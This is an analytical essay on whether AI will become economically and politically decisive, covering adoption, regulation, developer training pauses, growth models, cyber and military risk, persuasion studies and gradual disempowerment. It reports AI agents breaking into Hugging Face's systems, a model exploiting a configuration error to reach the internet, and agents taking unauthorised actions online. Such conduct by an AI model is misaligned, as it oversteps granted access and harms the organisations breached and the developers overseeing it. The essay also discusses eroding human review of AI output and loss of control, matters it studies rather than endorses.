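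But that company had to accept that humans no longer looked at a third of its changes. Not every organisation has made that choice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans consistently reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without traces of AI. The share was typically eight points lower for changes with such traces, though this difference disappears when each contributor is weighted equally. How quickly AI can speed up its own adoption thus depends partly on how much unchecked work an organisation will tolerate. A hospital may tolerate less than a software company because it cannot undo a wrong operation the way the company can undo a bad change in minutes.

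Revenue at AI companies has grown faster than revenue from earlier technologies did, and at the two largest it more than tripled between January and August 2026. This is also some evidence of fast diffusion, since customers don't usually keep paying for something they never use. But revenue rises when people use AI more, even if their employer's results do not improve. At the company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose about twenty-fold in nine months, from $42 to $856 per developer, while output per developer rose 1.7-fold.

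Twenty per cent of McKinsey's respondents said cost had limited their organisation's use of AI, but this obstacle is shrinking faster than any other. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Sol comes within half a per cent of Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. Cheaper models will help companies that know how to use them, but most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe would remain even if AI were free.

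The evidence supports their account of what has to happen more strongly than it supports a delay of several decades. Factory owners had to wait for buildings to wear out, while the software company rebuilt its review process in months. Even under nearly ideal conditions, its developers needed about nine months of using AI to double their output. Reorganising office work will probably take years, and the time will vary widely between sectors. Work that depends on buildings, machines or official approval could take much longer.

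### Laws that slow use

In some fields the law limits how much AI can speed up work. A clinical trial has to run until doctors can see what happened to the patients. AI can find a promising drug sooner, but it can't show within a week whether people live five years longer. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, six of them for trials. If AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take six years. AI could shorten the trials themselves by finding suitable patients faster or by predicting results from early measurements, but regulators would first have to accept such predictions as evidence.

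Most countries require a licensed person to prescribe medicines, represent clients in court or approve the plans for a bridge. AI may do most of the preparation, but the professional has to check the result and take responsibility for it. The number of licensed people then limits output, as the number of code reviewers does, except that an employer cannot hand the checking to another AI system. Legislators can change these rules, but they have good reason to wait until they know how often the systems fail.

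The European Union's AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. Companies that supply or use AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or exam marking have to meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. Legal limits can therefore loosen, and for now these mostly affect how companies prepare.

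The Act also applies to the developers of the largest models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about the amount used for GPT-4, poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act does not limit training compute, and a developer that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing can afford the tests, so it hardly slows growth in compute, data and model size.

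### Pauses in training and release

AI companies have also paused some of their own work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI later stressed that the pause "did not halt all research".

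OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company saying it resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning in the summer after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules, according to Mills and Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

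Anthropic later postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making sure that a model does what its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. It did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

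UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and that it has suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public.

| Developer | Measure in 2026 | Status at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning (August) | Over |
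| OpenAI | Pause in training its most capable models (September) | Over since 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pause in some reinforcement learning (summer) | Over after several weeks |
| Anthropic | Delay to pretraining its next model | Until January at the earliest |
| Anthropic | 14-day wait before new models help build successors | In force |
| Anthropic | No public release of new frontier models | In force |

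Short pauses hardly change an exponential trend. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a six-week delay makes the largest run on any given date about 16 per cent smaller, and an 11-day delay makes it about 4 per cent smaller. If Anthropic added six weeks to every yearly generation of models, growth would fall to about 3.9-fold a year. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because construction of data centres continues during a pause, and the postponed run can start with more chips.

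The 14-day wait is aimed at the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It slows Anthropic little at present, because the previous model can keep working during those two weeks. It would matter more if progress accelerated, since two weeks is about an eighth of the time between models released every four months but almost half the time between models released every month. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

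Limits on release slow public use of an AI model, but the developer can still use the model to speed up its own research unless it restricts internal use too. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for more safety tests because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems. In September the company reserved Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic has restricted internal use at least once, by postponing the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

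Restraint by one company also leaves its rivals free to continue. The month Anthropic announced its measures, OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary subscribers, although it was the company's first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI says it expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. Training would slow for long only if the leading developers held back together or a government made them.

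Trials, licences and rules for high-risk uses affect the growth of compute and other AI inputs only indirectly, through developers' revenue. The effect has probably been small so far, because much of the recent growth in sales has come from programming, which needs no licence. It would grow if developers came to need income from medicine, law or public administration to pay for new data centres.

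## Whether widespread use would make AI decisive

Even if people come to use AI for almost everything, economic growth may hardly change, just as it hardly changed when computers spread. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. American economic growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, both before and after people began using computers.

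### Solow's paradox

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This was partly because the gains took time to arrive. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised around computers, but it slowed again about ten years later even though chips kept improving.

Another part is that plentiful things become cheap. An input's share of the economy depends on its price as well as its quantity, and fast growth in the quantity usually pushes the price down. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the standard formula

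share of spending = α × (quantity of the input / total output)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here α is the input's importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily inputs can replace each other. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so when an input grows a thousandfold relative to output, its share falls to a thousandth of what it was, unless people find new tasks for it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) describes two opposing effects on machines' share of the economy. The share grows when machines take over more tasks and shrinks when their products get cheaper. Farming, for example, became far more productive, but its share of output is falling towards zero. We therefore can't infer AI's share of the economy from how fast compute doubles.

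### Half of all tasks for free

Economists who study automation treat production as a long list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones combine the tasks with

output = A × [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1 − β) × (L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- β is the share of tasks that machines do.
- K is the amount of work the machines can do, and L is the amount people can do. Each spreads evenly over its own tasks.
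- A stands for everything else that makes an economy productive.
- ρ is (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, which means that more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with unlimited free scans still needs nurses. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

output = A / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

If people do everything, output is A × L. Suppose AI does half of all tasks for free, in any quantity. K is then unlimited, the first term vanishes, and output is A × L / (½)², or four times as much as before. Output doubles because workers move to the remaining tasks, giving each twice as many workers, and doubles again because the free tasks are in unlimited supply. After that, output stops rising however fast AI improves, because it is limited by the half of the tasks that people still do. If AI does 90 per cent of tasks for free, output rises a hundredfold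 (1/0.1²) and then stops rising.

The table shows output when AI's capacity is large but limited. It gives capacity as a multiple of the human workforce and output as a multiple of what people produce without AI.

| AI capacity | AI does half of tasks | AI does 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 workforces | 3.6 | 11 |
| 100 workforces | 3.96 | 55 |
| 1,000 workforces | 4.0 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 |

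If AI's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would go from the equivalent of 10 human workforces to 100 in two and a half years. That would raise output fivefold if AI did 90 per cent of tasks, but by only 9 per cent if it did half of them. The share of tasks left to people therefore matters more than the growth rate of compute. More compute can still have a large effect if it lets AI do tasks it could not do before, but trends in compute don't show which tasks those will be.

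With unlimited AI, output rises by a factor of (1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ)). If σ is 0.3, output rises 2.7-fold when AI can do half the tasks and 27-fold when it can do 90 per cent. If σ is two thirds, the increases are 8-fold and 1,000-fold. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth models of AI use values of σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on data on how capital has replaced labour in the past. Nobody has measured σ for an economy full of AI, and it may not stay constant. *GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's growth model, acknowledges that a single fixed value simplifies a much more complex pattern.

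The fourfold gain also requires displaced workers to be as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that workers don't change tasks, and find only a twofold gain. An accountant can't become a nurse in a month, so the early gains would probably be closer to twofold.

### From a tenth of a point to explosive growth

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who published it in 2024. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same method, in which the effect on productivity depends on two numbers:

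productivity gain ≈ share of the economy that AI affects × average cost saving there

If AI saved 15 per cent of costs in 5 per cent of the economy, for example, productivity would rise by 0.75 per cent in total, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu's estimate is also below 0.1 points a year, and that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. That would be a large addition to growth of 2 per cent.

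*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that the low figures depend on two assumptions: firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and the savings will be smaller on hard tasks than on the easy ones researchers have studied. Both are reasonable for a given generation of AI, but the share can change quickly when models improve. Penn Wharton counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, so the estimate would rise greatly if a new model increased that proportion from 45 to 55 per cent in many jobs.

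*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the opposite case, in which AI replaces human labour altogether. An economy can build more machines whenever it likes, but it can't build more people. If AI can do every task, this limit disappears, and output grows in proportion to capital:

output = B × K

growth rate of K = share of output invested × B − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 per cent of output, that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and that capital is worth 2.5 times annual output. B, the annual output per unit of capital, is then 0.4, and capital grows 3 per cent a year. If better AI doubled B, capital would grow 11 per cent a year. If B doubled again, capital would grow 27 per cent a year. If AI also did the research that raises B, growth would keep speeding up.

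The formulas for modest and explosive growth hardly conflict, because they apply to different shares of tasks being automated. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks in production.

### Research on the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti call these bottlenecks weak links. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output. If AI did all the work of software in unlimited amounts, output would rise by only about 2 per cent when σ is 0.5. They estimate that all the work people do at a computer makes up a third of output. Unlimited AI for that work would raise output by 50 per cent at the same σ, and by less than 20 per cent at their preferred σ of 0.3.

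Jones and Tonetti also find that past growth came mostly from using machines for new tasks. If Americans had stopped automating further tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would have been lost. This supports the conclusion from the worked case, but the data are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

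Their simulations give very different results depending on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, annual growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. But the fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate, so the economy is not yet on that path.

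In the slow simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or permanently leaves 3 per cent to people. Growth explodes much later in the first case and falls to a very low rate in the second. We might therefore be unable to tell from the next few decades of growth statistics which case we are heading for.

Other recent papers show that weak links need not be permanent. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI improves at a task by collecting data from it. When tasks are complements, companies put more capital into those where data are scarce, so automation can spread until machines do everything. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both results depend on automation continuing to spread, which the sceptics doubt.

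The limits most likely to last are physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes between tasks that are too expensive to automate while compute is limited and tasks that no amount of compute would automate. Only the second kind would preserve human work if compute were unlimited, and a single essential task would be enough. Jones and Tonetti's candidates are rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Robots may eventually do some of these things, but AI's progress in programming is weak evidence of when they will.

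Even if growth has a permanent limit, the economy could be greatly transformed before reaching it. At 30 per cent growth a year, output increases fourfold in about five years and a hundredfold in almost 18. An economy that automated 90 per cent of its tasks within two decades would therefore grow explosively for most of that time before it reached the limit. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents Jones's essay as a case for small effects in the medium term, but Jones also thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will eventually accelerate.

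### Cyberattacks and military power

Jones adds that weak links may speed up the dangers of AI even as they slow down its benefits. The formula for complements shows why. Take an input that accounts for a share s of output, and change its quantity by a factor of x while everything else stays the same. With σ at 0.5,

new output / old output = 1 / (1 − s + s/x)

For software, s is about 0.02, so unlimited software would raise output by 2 per cent. Losing 90 per cent of it would lower output by 15 per cent, and losing 99 per cent would lower output by two thirds. These losses are only illustrations, because companies have backups and most attacks hit a few systems for a few days. But they show how an AI system could do great harm through a small part of the economy, long before it could do most people's jobs.

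There is some evidence that attackers already use AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and groups linked to governments using AI tools in their operations. The companies see only what happens on their own systems, so the analyses don't show how common such attacks are or how much AI contributed. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence of what AI agents can do by themselves, although it caused nothing like a national emergency.

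The same ability helps defenders. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which could give a user with limited access full control of a computer. The AI system also drafted the repairs. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly organisations install the repair, which may take months at a hospital with old equipment.

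In a contest, being slightly better than the opponent can matter more than the absolute level of ability. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity to greatly increase their use of AI. They think such contests may require the most advanced models even when cheaper ones are good enough for ordinary work. Growth in compute could then determine who wins without making anyone richer, though it may change nothing if both sides' compute grows equally fast.

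The same reasoning applies to war. The United States spent about $2 billion developing the atomic bomb, roughly 1 per cent of one year's output, and the weapon has shaped world politics ever since. AI could give an army a similar advantage if it guided drones through radio jamming or found targets much faster than the enemy could. But an army also needs the drones, ammunition and fuel, and a lead of a few months in AI may not give it enough time to produce them. Armed forces rarely publish their test results, so there is too little public evidence to estimate how large an advantage AI provides.

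### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first reported in June 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with either an AI model or a person. The chats in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

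The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best debaters and tournament players could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the proposals and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Most later returned for another experiment, after practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
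|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best players from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, more so than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

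The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the same charity for years, though they normally work face to face.

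When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers no longer detected an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were paid to take part, whereas a campaign has to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

If a campaign got one voter in twenty to have such a conversation, the average attitude across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points immediately and 0.1 points after ten months, and not every change of attitude changes a vote. That could decide a very close election if the conversations took place just before it and the other side had no equally good AI, but it would rarely decide any other election.

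The companies that run the most popular chatbots, by contrast, already have hundreds of millions of weekly users. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could influence a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access. In that case, the companies would hold the power, not the AI.

### Delegation and the authority to decide

AI could also gain influence because people hand decisions to it. An office might first let AI recommend which benefit claims to approve, with an official checking each one. The recommendations are usually right and checking takes time, so the office checks fewer of them. An official who has to approve 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. After some years, the AI in practice makes the decisions, although officials still sign them. Few of the staff can then judge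 a difficult case themselves, so going back to the old procedure would mean hiring and training new people.

Competition pushes firms the same way, because checking everything slows them down. The software company that doubled its output with AI ended up accepting about a third of its changes without human review. Nobody there planned to give up control of the code, and each step was reasonable by itself.

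In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues extended this argument to society as a whole and called the outcome gradual disempowerment. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and companies need them as workers. This gives ordinary people bargaining power that doesn't depend on any law. If AI did all this work, governments and companies would have less reason to consider people's interests, even if no AI system rebelled and every election and court remained in place.

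How much bargaining power people would lose depends again on whether machines can do the last tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the owners of capital eventually receive all income if machines can do everything. If people permanently keep even 3 per cent of tasks, machine work becomes so cheap that nearly all income eventually goes to workers instead. The economic part of the argument therefore requires almost complete automation, unlike the part about unchecked decisions.

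The main reply is that institutions keep the authority to decide. Ministers, judges and company boards can ignore an AI system's advice, limit its use or switch it off, and voters can replace ministers who don't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of people's work. The history of Robodebt, an older automated system in Australia, supports this reply. From 2016 the scheme used a crude calculation of income to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The government ended it and repaid people after a court case in 2019 established that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

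But the scheme ran for years, even though its error was simple enough for a lawyer to explain in a page. Authority over a system is only useful if somebody can tell that a decision is wrong and the institution can manage without the system. Both conditions get harder to meet as AI handles more complicated work. Researchers could test them by recording how often officials overrule an AI system, or by having an office work without it for a week. Until they do, gradual loss of control is plausible, but nobody knows how fast it would happen.

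### Which reading of "decisive" the evidence supports

In the mildest sense of "decisive", AI only has to be a major industry, and its developers' revenue shows that it already is. An industry this large affects share prices and electricity supply even if its customers gain little.

The evidence does not yet show that AI is a general-purpose technology on the scale of electricity. AI has changed programming, and nothing in the growth models rules out similar changes in other office work. But most American firms still don't report using it, and the share of organisations that see any effect on profits has not risen in a year. AI will probably reach that scale eventually, since even the economists who stress weak links expect large effects in the long run.

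In the strongest sense, AI would be decisive if it multiplied economic growth or took important outcomes out of human control. Present evidence does not support the claim about growth, which would require AI to take over most tasks, including physical ones, within a few decades. Loss of control would require much less automation, because a cyberattack or a habit of approving AI output without checking it could matter while people still do most of the work. Experiments and incidents show that AI has some of the necessary abilities, but there is no public evidence that it has yet decided an election, a war or a government's policy.
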